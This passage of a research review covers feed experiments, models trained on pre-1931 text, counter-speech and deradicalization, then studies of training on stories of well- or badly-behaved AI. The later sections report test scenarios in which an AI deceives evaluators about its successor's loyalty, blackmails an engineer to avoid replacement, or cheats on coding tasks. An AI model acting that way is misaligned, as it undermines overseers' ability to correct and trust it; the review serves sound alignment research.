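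*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which people who saw news from the other side came to dislike their opponents less. The difference may come from the source, since a news outlet may irritate readers less than an opposing politician does. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* tested for the same kind of backfire and found little, so backfire doesn't seem to be the usual response.

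More recent experiments also have mixed results. The 2025 YouTube study that summarises Chen's work included four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used an imitation of the site with real videos. More slanted recommendations had little effect on their policy opinions, at least in the short term.

In the same year, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did find an effect in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 American election campaign, they used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. It moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy up for some people and down for others. Moving the posts up made people's feelings towards the other party about two points colder on a 100-point scale, and moving them down made those feelings about two points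 warmer.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views to the right on some current issues, including the investigations into Donald Trump. Switching it off had no comparable effect. One reason may be that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed.

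### How the results fit together

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues showed people fewer posts from one side, but most of those posts weren't about politics, and the amount of incivility people saw hardly changed. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile political content people saw. As in the surveys on radicalization, the content people see seems to matter more than who it comes from or how it reaches them.

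The X experiment also suggests that adding material can have effects that removing it later doesn't reverse. Nyhan and colleagues, who for ethical reasons only reduced like-minded content, had already said that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

Most people hear more from their own side than from the other, mainly because of whom they befriend and follow, though platforms contribute. Seeing a different feed for a few weeks changes adults' opinions slightly or not at all. None of these experiments shows what years of one-sided reading would do, especially to someone who hasn't formed political views yet.

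### Models that learned only from old text

It would be unethical to raise a child on a restricted set of texts, but developers can train a model that way. The closest examples so far are models trained only on historical text.

One of the largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a cleaned web corpus, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

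The filter for anachronisms missed some documents, so talkie picked up a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Post-training is a bigger problem for studying its values. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other old reference books, but then used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this inevitably brought in modern influence, and only the base model comes close to having been trained just on older texts.

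*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter procedure for training TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters. The model was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from between 1700 and 1913. In post-training, each answer it learned from could contain only words from a historical source passage, plus common function words such as "the". Even so, the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because libraries often date a journal by its first issue, and later volumes of old journals had passed the filter.

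Other teams have built similar models. A group of economic historians, including Hans-Joachim Voth, who worked on the study of Nazi schooling, trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model for Classical Chinese.

These corpora exclude later text, but they include both sides of the arguments about socialism, empire and votes for women that people were having in print long before 1930. They are therefore not partisan echo chambers. They are one-sided only where nearly every published author agreed or where the opposing arguments came later.

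### What researchers know about their attitudes

Very little is known so far about TypewriterLM's attitudes. Luo and colleagues tested the model's knowledge, reasoning and ability to follow instructions, but not its attitudes. They describe it as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview" and note that social values from after 1913 could have leaked in without their tests detecting them.

The most direct measurement of talkie is a by-product of an experiment on people. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned 12 old moral survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household. They had talkie and GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, complete each sentence about 25 times with a judgment and a reason, and generally used each model's most common position.

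The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 subjects. Talkie called the death penalty for murder justifiable and interracial marriage "unsuccessful". But the researchers made disagreement more likely by choosing contested subjects, including four from survey questions on which public opinion had changed a lot. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers made it choose one. It also differs from talkie in size and post-training as well as in training data. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the modern twin would be a better comparison.

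They also compared talkie's answers with the oldest available Gallup polls, from 1936 to 1969. Its answers matched the majority's on five of eight questions. Coin tosses would match at least five 36 percent of the time. So talkie's answers clearly differ from a current assistant's, but there is no good evidence that they match what the public thought, even a few years after its cutoff.

Researchers have compared talkie with its twin, but not on attitudes. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. One test had each model rank an authentic answer and several wrong or anachronistic ones by probability. On questions that required filling in missing text, talkie's base model ranked the authentic answer first 39.5 percent of the time, and the twin did so 18.2 percent of the time. Much of this gap could reflect style, since a model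 trained on the web assigns modern wording a higher probability.

When the models had to write their own answers as, say, an American fashion writer of the 1870s, the order reversed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 out of 100 on these writing tasks, and talkie's chat version scored 32.9. Size and post-training explain much of the difference, but the result still shows that a model can imitate the past without being trained only on old text. Such training makes a period speaker the default persona, but a large model trained on everything can play that speaker better on request.

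A smaller example shows why a model's default behavior needs its own test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When a prompt began with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a stock anti-Semitic figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger model produced made-up population statistics about foreign Jews. When given a neutral opening for a news item from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, but they fit the idea that a model can learn a prejudice thoroughly and still express it mainly when the subject comes up.

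### What people printed and what they believed

People readily treat a historical model's answers as evidence about the past. In the main experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 121 people talked with the historical model talkie and tried to predict its moral judgments. Their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. Among the 119 people who did the same with GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. The talkie group was hardly more likely than the GPT-5.5 group to report reconsidering their own values.

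But a corpus counts words, not people. Suppose a share p of the population holds an opinion, and each of those people leaves behind k times as much surviving text on the subject as each person who disagrees. The opinion's share of the text is then

share of text = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

If 30 percent of people hold an opinion and each writes five times as much on the subject as someone who doesn't hold it, that opinion makes up 68 percent of the training text on the subject.

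Several things push k away from 1. People had to be able to write, find a publisher, and produce something a library would buy and keep, and someone later had to scan it. About 97.7 percent of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections. Trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, do include ordinary people's speech, but they supply only 0.07 percent. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) make a similar objection to talkie in *The Archive is Not a Toy*. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), they argue that white, male and elite voices dominate talkie's corpus, and that talkie presents bigoted answers as historical truth.

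A historical model also mixes generations. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from between 1800 and 1900, so much of its "1913 worldview" comes from authors who were dead by 1913. This might be one reason talkie's answers often differed from the Gallup polls, which were taken decades after much of its corpus appeared. Undisputed beliefs are another gap, because people seldom argue in print for what everyone around them takes for granted.

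Web corpora have the same problem, but historical models make it easier to see because their authors' views are now so unfamiliar.

### A changed feed and a whole corpus

In the feed experiments, changing what people read for three months had no measurable effect on their attitudes, but a historical model trained on different text gave the opposite answer to GPT-5.5 on ten of 12 moral questions. Using GPT-5.5 as the comparison exaggerates the effect of the training text, but the main reason the results differ is probably how much the people and the model had already learned.

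Three months is 0.6 percent of a 40-year-old's life, and Facebook takes up a small part of that time. The participants already had a political party, friends and years of news behind them, and they could ignore what they disliked. A base model starts with no views, and everything it learns about politics, including any counterarguments, comes from its corpus.

Changing an adult's feed is therefore more like continuing to pretrain a model that has already been trained on a wide range of text. Judging by the feed experiments, such a model should change little unless the new text is plentiful or covers a subject that was rare in its earlier training. The evidence from models roughly fits this. Partisan news and forum posts mostly shifted RoBERTa and GPT-2 only slightly, while state-scripted Chinese news had a large effect on Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese text.

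The historical models can't show whether one-sidedness has an effect of its own, because their training data differs from that of modern models both in what it includes and in what it leaves out. Talkie and its twin share no training text by design, and the twin learned from web pages instead of scanned books. A better test would keep the old text fixed and add modern text on the same subjects in small steps. If only the proportions matter, a mixture with 10 percent modern text should move the model's answers about a tenth of the way towards the twin's. If one-sidedness has an effect of its own, the first few percent of modern text should move them much further than that.

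## Counter-speech and deradicalization programmes

The feed experiments varied how much people saw of each side's ordinary posts. People write counter-speech to answer a particular hateful or extremist claim. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reviews 90 papers and describes tactics ranging from statistics and accusations of hypocrisy to jokes and threats of a visit from the police. Counter-speech may be meant for the person who made the claim, the people it attacks or bystanders. People without firm opinions are often the best audience, but most field trials have chosen users who had just posted something hateful, and they are probably among the hardest to persuade.

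### Counter-narratives in experiments

A counter-narrative challenges the story behind a hostile belief, such as the claim that a neighbouring people is violent by nature. *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation* (Carthy, Doody and colleagues, 2020) reviews 19 studies that tested one. In the 11 randomized experiments it could pool, counter-narratives reduced risk factors for radicalization, such as hostility to an out-group, by 0.38 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.52). Seven studies that only compared the same people before and after exposure found no significant change.

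| Technique | Randomized experiments | Change in risk factors, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable examples of the out-group | 6 | −0.40 (−0.70 to −0.11) |
| A rival account of the same events | 3 | −0.39 (−0.53 to −0.26) |
| Inoculation | 1 | −0.57 (−0.87 to −0.28) |
| Persuasion through a sympathetic character | 1 | 0.08 (−0.39 to 0.55) |

The differences between techniques could be due to chance. All three tests of rival accounts come from a single publication on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Most participants in the reviewed studies were students. Only three studies showed participants a message before countering it, and in most the "narrative" was a prejudice participants already held, such as Romanians' views of Hungarians, so the review is mostly about reducing prejudice.

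In one experiment, film clips of Muslims helping other Americans made viewers less inclined to keep their distance from Muslims, but raised their scores on a measure of "symbolic threat" by 1.68 standard deviations. That measure included the statement that most people would think less of a Muslim, so the clips may have reminded viewers of other people's prejudice without increasing their own.

Three studies measured what Carthy and colleagues call intent to act violently, and none found an effect. That label overstates what the studies measured. One asked about support for American military action in Muslim countries, and the other two asked whether people agreed with extremist statements. None of them observed whether participants acted violently.

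### Replies to hateful posts

Field trials on Twitter, now X, measure behaviour, though only online. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) followed 1,350 users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets. They randomly assigned 538 to a control group and the rest to receive one public reply from a neutral-looking account. For 259 users, the reply appealed to empathy ("For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this"). It warned another 269 that friends and family could see the tweet, and showed the remaining 284 a picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting".

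Humour and warnings had no consistent effect. Users who received the appeal to empathy were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet and sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, the deletion result just misses significance (p = 0.053), and the result for later tweets is weaker (p = 0.112). However, a joint test across four outcomes favours empathy.

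Two later trials used similar methods. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate speech*, replied to xenophobic tweets (n = 2,102). Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, studied 2,664 users and compared standard messages with replies that the language model Llama 3 tailored to each post.

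| Trial and type of reply | Users who deleted the post, compared with control | Later hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hangartner: empathy | 8.4 points more | 1.3 fewer in four weeks, not significant |
| Gennaro: taking the victim's perspective | 3.6 points more | No significant change |
| Gennaro: disapproval | 1.5 points more, not significant | No significant change |
| Bär: standard empathy | 3.2 points fewer, not significant | No significant change |
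| Bär: standard warning | 0.6 points more, not significant | 1.0 fewer in two weeks |
| Bär: AI-written empathy | 3.4 points fewer | No significant change |
| Bär: AI-written warning | 1.9 points fewer, not significant | No significant change |

Bär and colleagues found roughly the reverse of the 2021 result. They suggest that the platform had become more hostile by 2024, which would make its users harder to influence. The result could also be due to chance. They made 12 comparisons with the control group, and even if counter-speech had no effect, 12 independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result almost half the time. The safest reading of the three trials is that a single reply from a stranger does very little, and that nobody yet knows which kind works best.

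Deleting a post is also poor evidence of a change of mind. Of the 418 replies from users in the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the attack or attacked the account that had written to them. In the 2021 trial, users who received the empathy message sent about 92 fewer tweets overall, but the xenophobic share of their tweets did not fall significantly, so they may have just tweeted less for a while without changing their views.

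The largest trial, reported in Jahani, Kolic and colleagues' *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), shows something similar. It studied 73,136 Nigerian X users who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. For 20 weeks, half of them were eligible to see a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities appealed for goodwill between groups. Hateful posts fell by 2.5 percent in that half, or an estimated 5.5 percent among those who received the video, and about three quarters of the effect lasted for the next four months. But the total number of posts also fell, by 4.6 percent, and the campaign had no significant effect on hateful posts among the more hateful half of users.

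Counter-speech may do more to limit a post's audience. In Poland, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 AI-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, 2023). Engagement fell by over 20 percent on tweets with at least ten views. In the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, tweets that received a perspective message averaged 0.9 likes, against 2.0 in the control group, though this difference is also borderline after correction.

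### Fitting the reply to its reader

The failure of Llama 3's tailored replies was surprising, because a reply that addresses what someone wrote ought to be more convincing. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (July 2026), Cima, Miaschi and colleagues looked more closely at what kind of tailoring helps. They had Llama 2 answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit in 36 set-ups, which varied how much information the model had about the conversation and the commenter, and whether it had received further training. About 4,800 people rated replies from seven of the set-ups.

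Replies seemed slightly more persuasive when the prompt included earlier messages in the thread, with or without the commenter's own history. All four fine-tuned versions did worse than the ordinary model. These ratings don't contradict the field trial, because the raters were guessing what might persuade somebody else, while Bär and colleagues recorded what hateful users did next.

The reasons fine-tuning failed matter more for the question of training text. The rebuttals in one collection dispute hateful claims but rarely address the people who made them. After training on them, the model made no appeal or request to the commenter in 83 percent of its replies, while the ordinary model always made one. Training on everyday Reddit exchanges, about a fifth of them toxic, multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by nearly five. The model learned the manner of the text along with its content, even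 though its task was to calm people down.

The manner of a reply seems to matter in ordinary conversation too. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analyses more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter and finds that hate was lowest after people stated a plain opinion without insults, even if they offered no facts. The evidence is observational, so calmer discussions may also have attracted calmer people.

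### Inoculation before exposure

Inoculation is meant to prepare people to resist propaganda before they encounter it. The message first warns them that someone will try to persuade them. Then, much as a vaccine uses a weakened germ, it presents a weakened version of the argument and shows how to answer it. Braddock (2018), in *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization*, explains that the warning works by provoking reactance, the irritation people feel when they notice an attempt to control what they think. The rebuttal then gives them counterarguments they can use.

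*Vaccinating Against Hate* (Braddock, 2019) reports a trial with 357 people in the United States. Some first read an inoculation message from either a former extremist or a researcher, and everyone then read left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda. Inoculated readers felt more reactance and found the extremist group less credible. Readers with these reactions were less inclined to support the group. Neither the messenger nor the ideology made a measurable difference.

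Inoculated readers' intention to support the group was about 0.3 standard deviations lower, judging by the averages in Braddock's 2018 slides, though some of those averages disagree with one another. Braddock found no direct effect on intention, only an indirect one through reactance and credibility. This result is weaker than it sounds because readers were randomly assigned to the message but not to being irritated, and people who get irritated by extremists may be less inclined to support them anyway.

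Inoculation against propaganda can work without mentioning the propaganda's subject. CREST's *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical Islamist disinformation* describes a training video that explained misleading techniques, such as hasty generalization, without referring to Islam. People who had watched it agreed less with both Islamophobic and Islamist videos. Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024), in *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques*, used the same idea in a game about how extremists recruit people online.

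It is harder to show that inoculation changes what people do outside an experiment. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, targeted 967,640 X users with advertisements showing either an inoculation video or a control video, and saw no meaningful change in what they posted. But only about 7.5 percent of the targeted users were exposed. If the inoculation video had reduced bad posts by 5 percent among those people, the average for the whole group would have fallen by less than 0.4 percent, so the trial provides little evidence either way.

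### Claims that outlive their correction

Correcting a claim after someone has taken it in often works only in part. People may accept that the claim is false and still use it when they reason about something else. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In an experiment reported in Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Most readers remembered the correction, but many still mentioned the paint and gas when asked about the smoke or the explosions. They did so much less often if the reports also gave arson as an alternative cause.

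One explanation is that people prefer a story with a wrong cause to one with no cause. Another is that the claim comes to mind more easily than its correction, especially after many repetitions. Both could be true, and naming arson as the cause helps in either case, because it fills the gap in the story and gives readers something else to remember.

Walter and Tukachinsky's 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies found that corrections on average removed most but not all of a claim's influence. Corrections worked less well when they came late or when people had already encountered the claim several times. Researchers once worried that repeating a claim to refute it would strengthen belief in it, but later experiments have mostly not found this effect.

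### Leaving a movement

Someone who leaves a violent movement has to give up more than a mistaken belief. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Neutralizing Hateful Propaganda*, Braddock said that preventing someone from becoming a violent extremist is much easier than bringing them back. That is plausible, but the evidence on bringing people back is too poor to measure how much easier prevention is.

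Exit programmes help people who want to leave extremist groups, and prison programmes work with convicted offenders. Success can mean deradicalization (a change of belief) or only disengagement (a change of behaviour). Evaluators usually count reoffending, which measures only behaviour and misses anything the police don't discover. Reoffending is also rare, with Thomas Renard's 2020 study of 557 people convicted of jihadist offences in Belgium finding a terrorist reoffending rate below 5 percent. A programme could therefore report that 95 percent of its graduates stayed out of terrorism even if it had no effect.

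Rare outcomes also require very large samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in reoffending from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If a programme halved reoffending from 5 to 2.5 percent, n would be about 900, which is more terrorism offenders than most countries release in many years. A small programme can also look perfect by luck. With a true rate of 5 percent, a group of 50 would have no reoffenders at all about one time in 13.

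Most programmes have no proper comparison group. Exit programmes attract people who already want to leave, and prisons are more likely to release those who seem to have changed. Staff can misjudge who has changed. Usman Khan, who killed two people near London Bridge in 2019, had taken part in a British prison programme for extremist offenders. We can't infer a programme's average effect from one case, but this one shows that attendance is weak evidence that someone has changed.

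One of the better studies concerns former Tamil Tigers, whom the Sri Lankan government detained after defeating them in 2009. In *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2018), Webber, Chernikova and colleagues found that detainees who received a full rehabilitation programme, including job training, became less extreme over a year than those who received a minimal one. They argue that the full programme worked by giving detainees a new way to feel significant. But the assignment was not random, and detainees had an obvious reason to give moderate answers. Their movement had also just lost its war, which may make any ideology less attractive.

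Mentors, jobs and new friends are central to many programmes because a person who leaves a movement may lose friends, income and status at once. A rebuttal addresses only the narrative in the 3N model, while a job can restore some of the lost significance and new friends can replace the network. The person may also listen to a mentor who once belonged to the same movement when they would not listen to an official. These supports can keep someone away from violence even if their opinions stay the same, which fits McCauley's suggestion that programmes may do better not to try to change opinions.

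It is less clear whether jobs and family outside a terrorist group make people leave it. For *Why They Leave* (2017), Altier, Leonard Boyle and colleagues studied 87 autobiographical accounts by former terrorists. The former terrorists cited disappointment with the group, for instance with its leaders or strategy, more often than the attraction of a job or family outside it. New ties may matter more for staying out than for deciding to leave, though people who write autobiographies are hardly a typical sample.

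### Expectations for training text

The clearest prediction for a corpus from the warehouse fire experiment is that a rival account should counter a claim better than a bare denial. The sentence "paint did not cause the fire" still puts the paint next to the fire and gives a model no other cause to write about, whereas a document that blames arson does give it one. In the formula p = n_h / (n_h + n_o), each rival account adds to n_o, the number of documents in which the same opening continues differently. A model trained on denials might call the claim false when asked directly and still rely on it elsewhere, so tests should include questions that don't mention the claim but that it would help answer, like the ones about the smoke.

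Counter-narrative research also offers some support for a method that doesn't involve arguing. The technique tested in the most randomized experiments was showing people favourable examples of a group, and the equivalent for a developer is to add good examples to the corpus.

Inoculation theory puts the warning before the propaganda, and corrections of people's beliefs work better when they come soon after the claim. In models, however, later training partly overwrites earlier training, so rebuttals should have the most effect at the end. Developers could test this by training three copies of a model on the same claims and rebuttals, with the rebuttals placed before the claims for one copy, among them for another and after them for the third. If the early rebuttals worked best, that would be evidence that something like inoculation occurs in models. The effect would have to come from the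 counter-arguments alone, because reactance depends on having independence to defend, and a model has none. Text about misleading techniques should then weaken the effect of propaganda from opposing sides, as CREST's training video did.

In the Twitter trials, users who posted less also posted less hate. A model that refuses more political questions will also give fewer extremist answers, so researchers should report both the number of extremist answers and their share of all answers, excluding refusals.

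The social part of deradicalization has no counterpart in a corpus. A model can learn from memoirs how a neo-Nazi came to trust a mentor, and can write a convincing story about it, but this training doesn't give the model a friend or a job. If people leave extremist movements mainly because they form new ties, successful exit programmes are a poor guide to which texts a developer should add. Models may not be harder to change, though, because they also lack the friendships that keep people in a movement, and training on a little secure code was enough to undo GPT-4o's emergent misalignment. Developers can also keep an untreated copy of the model and ask it the same questions, a comparison that evaluators of prison programmes can almost never make.

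## Removing text about misbehaving AI and adding text about well-behaved AI

AI developers have already tried adding examples of well-behaved AI to training text because they worry about self-fulfilling misalignment. The web contains a great deal of writing about machines that deceive or overpower people, from science fiction to research on AI risk. A model that is trained on this writing and then told that it is an AI might act the way AIs in those texts usually do.

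In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues compared two remedies: removing text about AI and adding text in which an AI behaves well. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained on another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

### Four versions of the corpus

The unfiltered model trained on the original text. For the filtered model, the team deleted every document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language model", or that mentioned a robot or other thinking machine along with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The other two models trained on the unfiltered text with about 1 percent synthetic stories added. In these stories, an AI faces a hard choice and acts badly (for one model) or well (for the other). Many are written as news articles, research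 papers or textbook chapters, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

As a test, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 dilemmas, each with a good and a bad action. In one, an AI must design its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, even if the AI's own preferences are lost, or make the successor loyal to the AI's values while evaluators believe it follows the specification. Each model read the dilemma after a sentence such as "You are an artificial intelligence" and picked the letter of an action.

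Claude based 2,671 of the dilemmas on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the team generated matching stories for each. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching stories. The table shows how often each base model picked the bad action.

| Training text | Dilemmas with matching stories | Dilemmas without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 51% | 40% |
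| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. Examples of misbehaving AI made the model slightly worse on the dilemmas they matched and no worse on the rest.

Frequency alone can't explain this asymmetry. In the formula p = n_h / (n_h + n_o), good stories would have to outnumber the web's own relevant documents four to one to lower p from 45 percent to 9. The same number of bad stories should then have raised it to 89 percent, but the model reached only 51. One possible reason is that midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. A model trained to pick the correct option may favour the decent one because it looks more like a correct answer.

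### What the filter removed

The filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining text. The team wanted it to catch all 230 documents they had labelled as showing hostile machines, and accepted that it would delete much else, such as a report on a public discussion of military AI and a podcast transcript that was largely an advertisement for a networking course. Because the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, the fall from 45 to 31 percent doesn't isolate the effect of removing stories about bad machines.

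Ignorance alone doesn't explain the fall either, since a model that guessed would pick the bad action half the time. But the unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option for its position. The team put every question in both orders, so answers that depend only on position are bad half the time, and

measured rate = b/2 + (1 − b) × m

where b is the share of such answers and m is the rate of bad choices among the others. For most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40 and 60 percent of the time, which puts b at 0.2 or less. A true rate of 31 percent would then look like 35. Position bias could account for part of the gap between the two models, but probably not most of it.

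Tice and colleagues don't recommend filtering in practice. When they discussed a draft of *Alignment Pretraining* online, one of them explained that a model trained without text about misbehaving AI would understand AI risk less well, and so be less useful to safety researchers and policymakers.

### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed in the system prompt to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the unfiltered model picked the bad action 34 percent of the time on the dilemmas with matching stories, and the filtered model 28 percent. The model trained with good examples stayed at 9 percent.

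The model trained on bad examples fell to 21 percent, well below the unfiltered model. This resembles the 4chan experiment, in which models trained on abusive posts were easier to make polite. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, but their other results make it less convincing. They also trained some models on the stories only late, either during midtraining or in a short round of continued pretraining after it.

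| When the stories appeared | Tokens of stories | Good examples: before and after post-training | Bad examples: before and after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9%, 9% | 51%, 21% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6%, 14% | 67%, 42% |
| Final round only | 0.5 billion | 1%, 9% | 74%, 43% |

Stories about misbehaving AI did lasting harm when they were added late in training. Only the model trained on them from the start ended up better than the unfiltered one. It had seen about ten times as many of these stories, so the amount or the timing might explain the difference. The difference might also be due to chance. The team trained only one model per condition because each cost about $35,000, and the reported error margins cover differences between prompts but not between training runs.

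The last two rows help test whether the stories' share of the text or their total amount matters, because both models trained on the same 500 million tokens of stories. The stories made up 1 percent of the text when added in midtraining and half when added in the final round, where they had more effect on the base model. But the final round also comes later in training, so the comparison can't show whether the larger share or the later timing caused the difference.

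The two versions of the study report different results on how well the effects of post-training last. In the December 2025 draft, further training on harmless quiz questions and Python code largely undid those effects in the unfiltered model and the one with bad examples. In the 2026 version, similar training on about six times as much text changed very little.

The models trained on good examples were slightly less capable. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, the unfiltered model averaged 49 percent, the model with good examples throughout training averaged 45, and the model that got them only late in training averaged 47. The model with bad examples throughout averaged 46, so the drop may have little to do with whether the examples show good behaviour.

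The 9 percent is also less impressive beside other open models of about the same size. With the same system prompt, Olmo 2 picked the bad action 8 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for Olmo 3 and 19 percent for Llama 2. Those models differ in many other ways, but developers can evidently reach similar scores by other means.

### Stories written from the test

The most serious objection is that the stories were based on the test dilemmas, with about 2,800 stories of good behavior for each matched dilemma. The result on the textbook dilemmas shows that the models learned more than the answers to particular questions, but the same model wrote both sets of dilemmas, in the same format and on similar themes.

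Fiction that was less similar to the test worked much less well than the targeted stories. The team tried classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast artificial companion, and stories about a virtuous being whose name was an invented token. A reader of the draft suspected that similarity to the test explained much of the main result. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit the reply from one of the researchers that long stories are mostly plot and may contain a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI should behave.

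The effect was also narrow in other ways. Examples of well-behaved AI hardly changed the models' scores on the five main personality traits. They lowered the base model's scores for psychopathy and manipulativeness, but post-training removed most of that difference.

The good examples also didn't prevent emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained with them recommended total censorship when asked a question about ruling the world. More specific documents may work better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which documents broke the association between cheating on a task and being a bad character, so that models that learned to cheat no longer became bad in general.

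### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and trained copies of it on 340 million tokens of the same good or bad stories. They then trained these copies, and one that had not been trained on the stories, to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

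On the original dilemmas, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad stories mostly behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained without stories. Average scores did not differ significantly when the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. OpenAI suggests that either kind of story may make misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which then helps later training. The models might also have become better at detecting that they were being tested.

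Anthropic reports better results in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have, and on fiction about AIs that live up to it. In a test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

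These stories weren't about blackmail, which answers part of the objection to the work by Tice and colleagues. It is unclear why fiction worked for Anthropic and not for them. It may be because Anthropic's stories describe how the character thinks and feels about a decision, or because its models are probably much larger. In another Anthropic experiment, training on conversations in which the assistant avoided the bad action lowered misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant also explained its values in those conversations, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent.

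Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Those models behave better than their predecessors, but Anthropic also changed the example conversations and the reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the documents alone.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) is more cautious. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents that describe Gemini as having certain good traits. This improved the model's scores on most of their safety tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team also began to screen out documents that read like corporate praise of the model, which they called "propaganda", but never tested whether this helped.

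### When later training contradicts the documents

The post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* focused on toxicity and dangerous requests and covered little about deception or power. The effect of the good examples therefore lasted through training that mostly didn't contradict them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case, where later training does contradict the examples.

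Researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns trading voyages to crews. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew that has had the fewest voyages that year. Another set described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model with 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, then on 8,192 examples of the task in which both principles gave the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the model trained on the other set chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

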